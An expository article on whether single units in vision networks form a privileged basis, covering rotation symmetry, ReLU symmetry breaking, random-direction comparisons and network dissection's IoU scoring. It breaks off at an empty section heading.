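# Testing whether the standard basis of a vision network is special: network dissection, feature visualization and later evidence

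## What it means for the standard basis to be special

The standard basis of a neural network layer has one axis for each unit. To understand how a network recognises images, researchers often look at one unit at a time and give it a label, such as "table lamps" or "bicycle wheels". If random mixtures of units can be labelled equally well, there is no particular reason to focus on single units. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found random mixtures as easy to interpret as single units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, found that random mixtures matched far fewer human concepts than single units did.

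Whether the standard basis is special affects which research methods make sense. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) explains why for language models, and the same reasoning applies to vision. If the axes are arbitrary, a method that reads information off single units recovers nothing that a random direction would not. If the axes matter, a method that compares networks only by the distances between their activation patterns misses part of the representations' structure.

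### Units, activation space and directions

A network computes its answer in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually passes each sum through a simple function, the activation function. Each output of the layer is a unit, and its value for a given image is the unit's activation. Most of the vision networks in this literature are convolutional. In these networks, a unit, also called a channel, is a small filter that the network applies at every position of the image, so it produces a grid of activations, its activation map. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier used in many of the experiments, has 256 units. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) analyzes VGG-16, a classifier whose last convolutional layer has 512 units.

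If a layer had only two units, one could plot its response to an image as a point on a graph, with the first unit's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. A layer with 256 units needs 256 dimensions, but the geometry works the same way. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) defines activation space as all possible combinations of neuron activations, with the individual neurons (units) as its basis vectors. In a convolutional layer, each position in the image gives one point in this space.

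A direction is a vector of length one in this space, and projecting a point onto it gives a weighted sum of the units' activations. For example, the activation pattern (3, 1) has a projection of about 2.83 along (0.71, 0.71), the direction halfway between the two axes, which weights both units equally. Its projection along (1, 0) is 3, which is just the activation of the first unit. A single unit is therefore one direction among infinitely many. For an image x with activations φ(x), Szegedy and colleagues looked for the images that maximise ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩, where e_i is the axis of unit i, and then for those that maximise ⟨φ(x), v⟩, where v is a random direction. The two formulas differ only in the direction used. They wrote that anyone who looks at single units assumes that the units form a "distinguished basis".

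A rotation replaces all the axes of the standard basis at once with another set of mutually perpendicular axes, and it preserves every distance and angle between activation patterns. Rotating a layer's output destroys no information. Bau and colleagues made this point in 2017 by writing a network as g(f(x)), where f is everything up to the chosen layer and g is everything after it. If Q is a rotation, a new network that computes Qf(x), applies the inverse rotation and then applies g will classify every image exactly as the original does. The amount of information in the layer therefore cannot distinguish the standard basis from a rotated one.

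### Why a linear network has no special axes

The simplest case is a network with no activation function. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) uses the two-layer version, f(x) = W2 W1 x, where W1 and W2 are the weight matrices and W1 x is the hidden layer. Let O be any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). Replacing W1 with O W1 and W2 with W2 O⁻¹ gives the output W2 O⁻¹ O W1 x. Since O⁻¹ O cancels, the output is unchanged for every input.

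Suppose the two hidden units measure fur and grass, an image gives them the values (3, 1), and the next layer computes twice the first minus the second, which is 5. If we rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, the activations become (1.41, 2.83). The first unit then carries the difference between fur and grass, and the second carries their sum, each divided by √2. With weights of 2.12 and 0.71 in place of 2 and −1, the next layer still computes 5. A loss that depends only on the outputs has the same value for both networks, so it gives no reason to treat the fur and grass units as more fundamental than the rotated ones.

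The same freedom applies to any invertible matrix, not only rotations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. If we apply an invertible matrix to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow, the axes change but the model's output stays the same.

### How a ReLU picks out the axes

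Practical networks have activation functions. Older vision networks usually use the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLU breaks the symmetry because it acts on each unit separately.

The ReLU maps the pattern (1, −1) to (1, 0). The result is different if we rotate the pattern anticlockwise by 45 degrees, apply the ReLU and then rotate back. The first rotation gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged because it contains no negative number, and the inverse rotation returns (1, −1). In the linear network the rotation didn't change the output, but here the result depends on which axes the ReLU is applied along.

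Some changes of basis can still be undone after the ReLU without affecting the result. Swapping the two units turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), the ReLU gives (0, 1), and swapping back gives (1, 0), the same as applying the ReLU directly. Doubling a unit's activation before the ReLU and halving it afterwards also leaves the result unchanged. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) determined for which invertible matrices A there is an invertible matrix B such that applying A before the activation function has the same effect as applying B after it. Without an activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies, but with a ReLU, only reorderings of the units, positive rescalings of each unit, and combinations of the two do. These are exactly the matrices that map the set of positive half-axes onto itself, so one can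 recover the standard basis from the ReLU alone, without looking at any images. The order of the units remains arbitrary, so unit 13 in one network may have the same function as unit 200 in another.

An activation function singles out the units because it acts on each one separately, and nonlinearity alone is not enough. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a radial activation, which multiplies the whole activation vector by a factor that depends only on the vector's length. This function is nonlinear, yet it commutes with every rotation, meaning that rotating the vector before or after applying the function gives the same result. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) compares two versions of tanh. The ordinary version, which acts unit by unit, commutes only with reorderings and changes of sign, while a second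 version that matches it exactly along every axis commutes with all rotations. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) states the general lemma, which it traces to work of the early 1990s, that any unit-by-unit activation function fixes the basis unless it is affine (its graph is a straight line).

Experiments differ in where they apply the rotation, and the position matters. In 2017, Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's activations and then reversed the rotation before any further computation, so no ReLU acted on the rotated values and accuracy could not change. Godfrey and colleagues note that if a random rotation is instead applied just before the ReLU, no adjustment to the next layer's weights can compensate for it on all inputs.

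### Privileged bases

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the usual term for a special basis, "privileged basis", in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an early attempt to reverse-engineer language models. They call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture, such as the ReLU, encourages features to align with the basis dimensions. Later work uses a broader definition, in which a basis is privileged if some part of the architecture or the training procedure treats it differently from its rotations. The privileged basis is commonly the standard basis, but it can be a different one. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) built activation functions that act along other directions, and after training, the activations of small networks clustered around those directions instead of around the units.

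A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or a curve of a certain orientation. The term is loosely defined. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and lean towards the third, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit. They also assume, as most of this literature does, that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. A feature is axis-aligned when its direction lies on or near the axis of one unit.

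A privileged basis encourages features to align with units but does not force them to. The encouragement comes from the ReLU, which cuts off each unit separately, so a feature with its own unit can be cut off independently of other features. But a feature can also raise two units equally, producing the patterns (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on. The ReLU passes these patterns unchanged because all the values are positive, even though the feature lies midway between the two axes. Elhage and colleagues accordingly treat privilege as a minimal condition, because asking whether a unit is interpretable only makes sense if the basis is privileged, and even then the answer may be no.

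### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units can't be labeled with a single concept. *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. A unit like this, which responds strongly to several apparently unrelated things, is called polysemantic. This could happen simply because the features are not aligned with the units, as in the rotated fur-and-grass network above, where both units mix the two features even though the layer has a dimension for each. Another possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that the layer represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that are not perpendicular.

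A layer of two units can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, projection onto its own direction gives 1 and projection onto each of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU in the next layer turns into zero, removing the interference. If two features are present together, however, each projection gives 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small artificial networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot all lie on two axes, so under superposition some units must mix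 features.

The axes may be special even if individual units are polysemantic. De Varda and colleagues argue that a unit may respond to several things and still be more selective for particular information than a random combination of all the units.

### Four claims about the axes

"The basis is special" can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Calling the standard basis special can mean that the architecture treats its axes differently from other directions. This can be tested mathematically by checking which changes of basis pass through each operation in the layer. The answer can vary within a single network and between similar ones. The standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, applies a ReLU to the output of each block, while the newer ConvNeXt has no activation function there. The argument that the ReLU makes the axes special therefore applies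 to the block outputs of ResNet-50 but not to those of ConvNeXt.

A stronger claim is that single units are easier to interpret than other directions. This can't be derived mathematically, so testing it requires a measure of interpretability, such as human judgement or agreement with labelled images, applied in the same way to units and to a set of comparison directions. The choice of comparison directions matters a great deal, because units might be much easier to interpret than random directions but harder to interpret than directions an algorithm has fitted to the activations. Units would then be more interpretable than chance, but they would not be the best directions to study.

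Others call the standard basis special if separately trained networks arrive at the same axes. To test this, researchers train networks from different random starting weights, pair up their most similar units, and see whether the match gets worse when they rotate one of the networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) calls the two possibilities the "convergent" and "arbitrary" basis hypotheses. The test needs no human labels, so it cannot show that the shared axes mean anything to a person. Two networks could both have a unit that responds to the same mixture of inputs that makes no sense to people. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that shared axes would follow from the constraints of the task.

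The remaining claim is that the network's performance depends on its axes. Testing this requires intervention. Brown and colleagues rotated a layer just before its activation function, froze it, and retrained the layers above, but accuracy did not recover. Other experimenters switch units off and record which classes lose accuracy. This shows that the network uses those units, but it is evidence about the axes only if someone also removes other directions and compares the drop in accuracy.

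In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Brown and colleagues found that performance depends on the basis, but that networks trained from different starting weights do not converge on the same basis. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examines the residual stream, the running sum that carries information between the layers of a language model. The stream's architecture gives almost no reason to prefer one set of axes over another, yet a few of its coordinates take values far larger than the rest. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the optimiser Adam, which scales the update to each weight separately, causes this. Models trained with random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream performed essentially as well as models trained without them, so the network did not need its axes to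 stand out.

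## Inspection by eye of the images that excite a unit most

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many images through the network, sort them by the unit's activation and look at the top ones. If they all show white flowers, the researcher calls the unit a white-flower detector. By 2013 several groups had interpreted networks this way. They applied the method to units and did not ask whether other directions would give equally clear results.

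### The practice before 2013

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) described the method and its difficulties. The researcher has to decide how many top images to keep and then work out what they have in common, and perhaps only part of each image drives the unit. Erhan and colleagues preferred to construct an image by adjusting its pixels until the unit's activation stopped rising, which others later developed into feature visualization. They tried this on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of natural images, and concluded that interpretation was possible "at the unit level". They also checked that the pattern constructed for one unit mostly did not excite the others. This check compared units only with each other, so it did not show whether a weighted sum of several units would have an equally clear preferred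 pattern.

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, stated the underlying assumption that hidden units can be interpreted as feature detectors, which should respond strongly when their feature is present and weakly when it is absent. They based a score on this assumption. For each unit, they set a threshold that about 1% of random inputs exceed, took the inputs that excite the unit most, and altered them slightly, for example by rotating the image. The score is the share of altered inputs that still exceed the threshold, divided by the 1% base rate, so a unit scores 50 if half of its altered inputs exceed the threshold. Because the network's score is an average over units, rotating the layer's axes could change it without destroying any information.

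In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then looked for a unit that responds to faces. The idea came from the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one person or category. On a test set of 37,000 images, the best unit separated faces from other objects with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. The 48 images that excited this unit most confirmed that it responds to faces, though Le and colleagues warned that top images "may suffer from fitting to noise".

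Le and colleagues did compare their result with 100,000 randomly sampled linear filters, the best of which reached 74%. But these filters act on pixels, so the comparison shows that the deep network had learned something about faces that a simple filter misses. To learn whether the units were special, they would have had to test random mixtures of the network's own units.

In November 2013, two groups inspected networks similar to AlexNet. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, displayed the nine strongest activations of each channel they examined, using ImageNet's validation set (photographs kept out of training). The nine image patches for one unit in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but tracing the activations back to the pixels that caused them revealed that the unit was responding to grass in the background.

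In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) ranked about 10 million image regions by how strongly they activated a single unit, and displayed the top 16 for each unit examined. Some units matched a concept such as people or text, while one responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. Girshick and colleagues concluded that the network combines a small number of units tuned to particular classes with a distributed representation, in which many units jointly encode shape, texture and colour.

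### The comparison with random directions

A month later, Szegedy and colleagues published a paper challenging this practice. Its seven authors included Erhan, Goodfellow and Fergus, who had all published studies of single units. The paper is famous for another finding, that a nearly invisible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. The machine learning conference ICLR (2024) cited only that finding when it made the paper runner-up for a Test of Time award.

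Szegedy and colleagues selected the held-out images that excited a unit most, as others had done, then did the same for a random direction v, ranking the images by ⟨φ(x), v⟩. A random direction gives every unit some positive or negative weight, so its top images excite many of the positively weighted units and few of the negatively weighted ones. They laid out each set of images in a row and looked for a common theme.

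They did this first with a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the MNIST test set. They described one unit as sensitive to a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, and one random direction as sensitive to a loop at the lower left. Some labels needed an "or", such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" for a unit, and so did the label for a random direction. They then repeated the test with AlexNet and the ImageNet validation set, and found units for white flowers and for postures, and random directions for white dogs and for dogs with brown heads.

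"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) concluded that random directions in activation space are "semantically indistinguishable" from units, and that most of the meaning seems to lie in the space as a whole rather than in individual units. This cast doubt on the conjecture that networks assign the factors that make images differ, such as pose and colour, to separate units.

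Szegedy and colleagues compared their result with work by Mikolov and colleagues on word embeddings, where directions encode relations between words. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". They described these embeddings as stable only up to a rotation, meaning that the distances and angles between words are reproducible but the coordinates are not, so a single coordinate is unlikely to mean anything. The comparison shows that a space can encode meaning without having meaningful axes, but it is a weaker argument about AlexNet, whose ReLUs break the symmetry that makes the axes of word embeddings arbitrary.

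### What the rows of images can show

The rows are good evidence that the top images for some random directions share a clear theme. Researchers had taken such a theme as a sign that the network had dedicated the unit to it. But these directions were drawn at random after training, so there is no reason to think the network had dedicated them to anything. A shared theme is therefore not enough to support that inference.

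The stronger conclusion, that units and random directions are indistinguishable, requires knowing how often each gives a coherent row of images. If 90% of units and 20% of random directions did, a researcher could still fill one figure with coherent rows from units and another with coherent rows from random directions, and the two figures would look alike. Szegedy and colleagues printed a few example rows of each kind. They reported no interpretability score or count of directions that had a theme, and they did not ask raters to judge the rows without knowing which came from units.

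People also readily find themes where there are none. The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised this objection in slides for a reading group, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), and asked how much meaning people would find in a random collection of images of the same size. Shalizi cited *Human Rademacher Complexity* (Zhu, Rogers and Gibson, 2009), which measured how well people can learn random labels. The slides *Machine Learning Theory of the People* (2011) list some of the rules people invented to explain such labels, including whether a word "tastes good" and whether it "relates to motel service".

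This objection applies equally to the labelling of units and to the 2013 rebuttal, since both rely on an observer's impression that a row of images has a theme. Rows of randomly chosen images would have provided a baseline. Shalizi recorded that Ryan Tibshirani suggested at the same meeting that the units' axes might be more "prototypical" than random directions. A handful of examples cannot settle this, because it is a question of degree.

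Even if the themes are real, they may reflect a property of the layer that has nothing to do with its axes. The projections of two images x and y onto a direction v can never differ by more than the distance between their activation patterns:

|⟨φ(x), v⟩ − ⟨φ(y), v⟩| ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖

Suppose the top image for a random direction shows a white dog, and the layer gives other white dogs almost the same activation pattern. Their projections onto that direction are then almost as large, so they are likely to fill much of the row of top images. Rotating the basis doesn't change the distances between activation patterns, so a layer that places similar images close together can produce coherent rows in any basis.

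Another limitation is that top images come from the extreme end of a direction's range. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed how much this can hide in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, which recorded AlexNet's activations for the roughly 720,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. For one unit in a late layer, 59 of the top 60 images showed monarch butterflies. But these were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Of the images above the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% were not monarchs.

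That last figure sounds worse than it is, because only about one image in 580 showed a monarch. Even if only a tenth of the other images exceeded the threshold, they would number about 72,000, far more than all the monarch images. The unit carries information about monarchs, but much less than its top images suggest. Likewise, a unit and a random direction could have equally coherent top images but differ greatly over the rest of their range.

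The theme can also depend on which images the researcher searches. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports this problem in a language model, using sentences instead of images. For many units, the top sentences within any one collection of text followed a consistent pattern, but the pattern changed from one collection to another. Szegedy and colleagues used one set of images for each network, so they could not tell whether a theme belonged to the direction or to the set.

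### Hand-labelled units in scene networks

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), a larger study than the 2013 paper, gave a more favourable picture of single units. It compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One had learned to classify objects from ImageNet, and the other 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets, from the Places dataset. The scene network was trained without object labels.

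Zhou and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that excited it most, cropped to the region that drove the response. The worker named the common theme in free text, marked the images that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple colours to whole scenes. Zhou and colleagues mixed in three images with strongly negative scores, which the worker had to reject, to catch careless answers. A unit's precision was the percentage of images that fitted the worker's label.

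About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 15 units detected buildings and six detected lamps, each responding to a particular type of lamp. Of the 256 units in that layer, 115 did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues suggested that these might represent textures or parts.

Some evidence suggests that the workers did not simply imagine the themes they labeled. Zhou and colleagues counted the units that detected each kind of object and compared the counts with how useful that object is for telling scenes apart. The correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.54 for how often the object appears in scene images. If the workers had imagined the themes, there would be no obvious reason for the counts to correlate so strongly with usefulness. In 2017 Bau and colleagues also tested the labels on new raters. They showed the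 raters highlighted patches from 15 top images per unit, and the raters agreed with the original label for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. A second group found 91% of those labels descriptive.

This study improved on the 2013 figures by reporting a score and a rate of success, but it shared some of their weaknesses. Workers chose each label after seeing the same images that Zhou and colleagues then used to score it, and a high precision gives no information about images below the top 60. By this criterion, the unit Gale and colleagues examined would count as a monarch detector.

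The study also lacked a comparison group, since workers labelled only units. A 60% success rate could mean that the units are special, or that people can label most directions in a trained network. Bau and colleagues made this comparison in 2017 with an automatic score, and counted 80% fewer unique detectors after a random rotation.

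## How network dissection scores a unit against labelled images

Network dissection scores each unit with a fixed calculation, rather than having a person look for a theme. Bau and colleagues treated each unit as a possible detector for every concept on a long list. They measured how well the regions where the unit is most active overlap with the regions labelled with each concept. The calculation works for any direction in activation space, so they could repeat it after rotating a layer.

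### The algorithm

The labelled images come from Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. Its labels fall into six categories. ADE supplies the scenes and many of the objects and parts, Pascal-Context supplies more objects, and Pascal-Part supplies more parts. The materials come from OpenSurfaces and the textures from the Describable Textures Dataset. A program added the sixth category, colour, by assigning each pixel one of eleven common colour names.

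Most labels outline a region pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and dropped labels with fewer than 10 images. The average colour appears in 59,250 images, the average object in 491 and the average scene in 38. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report a total of 1,197 concepts in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the original paper, although their counts for the six categories add up to 1,376. Each concept defines a segmentation task, in which a detector must decide whether each pixel belongs to the concept.

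The first step is to run every Broden image x through the network and record the activation map A_k(x) of each unit k. This requires no further training. The second step is to choose a threshold T_k for each unit such that

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

where a_k is the unit's activation at any position in any image. The unit therefore exceeds its threshold at one position in 200. Because each unit has its own threshold, a unit with large activations has no advantage over one with small activations. Doubling a unit's activations doubles T_k and selects the same positions. Reordering the units makes no difference to the layer's score either. The score is thus unaffected by the changes of basis that a ReLU allows, but it can change under a rotation.

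An activation map is much coarser than the image, so the third step is to enlarge it to the size of the labelled regions. Bau and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest values in the map. The pixels where the enlarged map is at least T_k form the unit's binary mask, M_k(x).

The fourth step is to compare this mask with L_c(x), the set of pixels labelled with concept c. The score is the intersection over union:

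IoU_{k,c} = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The numerator counts the pixels in both masks, and the denominator counts the pixels in at least one. Both counts are summed over the whole dataset before the division, so each pair of unit and concept gets one score. The denominator grows when the unit is active where the concept is absent, or inactive where the concept is present. The monarch butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues examined made both kinds of error, which its top images did not show.

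The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as c. A photograph from the texture collection might show a lamp that nobody labelled, and without this restriction, a lamp detector that responded to it would get a lower score.

In the last step, Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep only the one with the highest score. They then count the different concepts detected in the layer to get its number of unique detectors, so six units that all match "lamp" add one to this count.

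The number of unique detectors depends partly on how many units a layer has. When Zhou and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet variant from 256 to 768 units, they found many more unique detectors, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. Rotating a layer does not change its number of axes, so this dependence does not affect a comparison between a layer and its rotated version.

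### What a score of 0.04 requires

Suppose a unit's mask contains 800 pixels, the concept's mask contains 1,000, and they share 120. The union is 800 + 1,000 − 120 = 1,680 pixels, so the IoU is 120/1,680, or about 0.07. The unit passes even though only 15% of its mask lies on the concept and the mask covers only 12% of the concept. With masks of these sizes, 70 shared pixels would be enough to pass.

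*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. It adds that the best example units in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and that just a small fraction of the units in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, exceed the cut-off.

The scores are low partly because the threshold fixes the size of the unit's mask. Suppose the mask covers 0.5% of the scored pixels and the concept covers a larger share, c. The IoU is highest when the whole mask lies on the concept. The intersection is then 0.005 and the union is c, so the IoU is 0.005/c. A concept that covers 5% of the scored pixels can therefore score at most 0.1, and one that covers 12.5% or more cannot exceed the IoU cutoff of 0.04, however precise the unit is.

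A concept can also be too small to pass the threshold. Even if it lies entirely inside the unit's mask, the IoU is c/0.005, which exceeds 0.04 only if the concept covers more than 0.02% of the scored pixels.

These limits assume that the unit's mask covers 0.5% of the scored pixels. Bau and colleagues set T_k using all the images in Broden, but they score each concept only on images labelled for its category, where the unit may be more or less active than it is across the whole dataset. If the mask covered 2% of those pixels, the upper limit would be 50% instead of 12.5%. The assumption holds best for colours, because every image has colour labels. Each pixel has one of eleven colour labels, so a colour covers about 9% of pixels on average, and a perfectly precise detector for a colour with that coverage would score only about 0.055.

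Under the same assumption, if the unit's mask were placed independently of the concept, the expected IoU would be at most about 0.005, one eighth of the 0.04 cut-off. This makes the cut-off look less lenient, but it is not a full test of significance. Masks consist of connected patches, and each unit is compared with 1,197 concepts, which gives it many chances of a lucky match. A rotated layer is a better baseline because its directions have the same chances.

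Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off on the grounds that other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports comparisons between networks more than it supports the label of any particular unit.

### Which concepts appear at which depth

In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the first two convolutional layers, while objects and parts become more common in the last one. The labels people wrote show the same trend. Of the 57 first-layer units that people could interpret, 36 responded to colours and 19 to textures. In the fifth layer, 114 of 194 responded to objects.

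In 2020, Bau and colleagues found a similar progression in a VGG-16 network trained to classify scenes. Units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, while units two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part.

The detectors also vary with the training task in ways that make sense. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. If the labels were an artefact of the scoring, there would be no obvious reason for this network to lack colour detectors.

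### Whether people agree with the labels

Bau and colleagues compared their labels with phrases that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had collected from people in 2014 to describe the units of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They counted a unit as interpretable if new raters accepted its phrase. Raters then saw the top patches of these units with either the human phrase or the network dissection label, without knowing which it was, and voted on whether it described most of the patches.

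| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases judged descriptive | Network dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels come closest to the human ones in the fifth layer, where Bau and colleagues later rotated the axes. Even there, the gap depends on the type of concept. Raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units, compared with 90% of the human phrases. For the 23 texture units, they accepted 39% of the automatic labels and 96% of the human phrases. For the 21 scene units, the automatic labels did slightly better, at 86% to 81%.

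Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden's limited vocabulary of colours and textures. The limit on IoU for large concepts may also contribute. Suppose blue covers 9% of the pixels and sky covers 3%. A unit that responds only to blue, with half its mask on the sky, has an IoU of about 0.056 for blue and 0.077 for sky, so it gets the label "sky" although "blue" describes it better.

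The check also leaves out the units that people could not interpret, so the 71% applies to only 194 of the 256 units. Like the 2014 study, it covers only each unit's top patches.

### How IoU compares with other scores

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined how well different scores detect this sort of mistake. They describe each evaluation with two lists of numbers, one giving the unit's activation for every input and the other recording whether the concept is present in that input. A score compares the two lists. This framework covers 19 earlier methods, including network dissection, which treats each pixel as an input.

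In one introductory example, a unit is active for images of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not for images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The correct label is "pet". The share of images activating the unit that contain the concept is the same for "animal" as for "pet", since all three pets are animals. The share of images containing the concept that activate the unit is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet" alike. Of the three scores, only the IoU singles out "pet", at 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

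Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests and applied them to 18 scores. In the missing labels test, they started with a good label for a unit and deleted half of the concept's annotations at random, which made the concept too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random annotations until the concept was twice as common, which made it too broad. The score should fall in both cases. The tests covered real units from vision and language models as well as simulated ones, and a score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests.

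Only five scores passed: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines results from many thresholds. For real units, IoU fell in 94% of cases when labels were missing and in almost all cases when there were extra labels. The share of active inputs that contain the concept never fell when there were extra labels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used essentially this share to score their hand-labelled units in 2014, and the human check of network dissection is close to it.

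Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones for units whose function they already knew, such as the output units of a classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, IoU 0.81, and the share of active inputs containing the concept 0.67. They suggest that IoU does worse than correlation because it records only whether each activation is above or below a threshold, and it is hard to find one threshold that suits every unit.

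### What the threshold leaves out

Network dissection uses all the images but ignores differences in activation below the threshold. A unit could respond weakly to a second concept in thousands of images without affecting its label.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tried to measure how much of a unit's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set each unit in a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the unit most. The top 0.2% of images accounted for about 1.5% of the unit's total effect, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

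These figures do not apply directly to network dissection, because its 0.5% is a share of positions within images, and those positions may be spread over a much larger share of the images. A strongly activating image also matters more than an average one, since 0.2% of the images produced 1.5% of the effect. Still, most of a unit's effect comes from images that do not activate it especially strongly.

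Some units respond to different concepts at different strengths. One late ResNet-50 unit responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng describe such a unit as a weighted sum of concepts and choose the weights to predict its activation over its whole range.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activations into five ranges and found the best label for each range. In the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, lower ranges tended to match general concepts such as buildings or sky, while higher ranges matched more specific objects. In what they describe as a subjective judgement, about 85% of 128 units matched unrelated concepts somewhere in the five ranges.

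Other evidence also supports concentrating on the top range. When La Rosa and colleagues applied their method to untrained networks, every range received generic labels such as "black or blue or grey", so these labels indicate that a range has no particular meaning. In the trained ResNet-18, 93% of units had such labels in the lowest range, but none did in the top two. Yet the average IoU was highest in the lowest range, at 0.27, and only 0.09 in the top range. Large masks overlap a lot by chance, so IoU scores are not comparable between masks of very different sizes.

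When La Rosa and colleagues masked the top 0.5% of activations, 12.9% of the network's predictions changed. Masking the whole top range, which also includes weaker activations, raised this only to 13.8%. Masking any of the three middle ranges changed between 11.6% and 12.9% of predictions. The strongest activations have a large effect for their number, but the network also uses weaker ones.

The threshold also affects which types of concept are chosen as labels. When La Rosa and colleagues lowered it for 100 units, colours became more common among the labels and objects less common. They take this as evidence that units respond to different concepts at different levels of activation, and they reject mask size as the explanation because colours and objects have similar average areas. Mask size may still contribute, because IoU depends on a concept's total area over the dataset, and the eleven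 colours that divide up every image have much larger totals than most of the hundreds of objects. Lowering the threshold enlarges a unit's mask, which raises the highest IoU a colour can reach.

### Concepts missing from Broden

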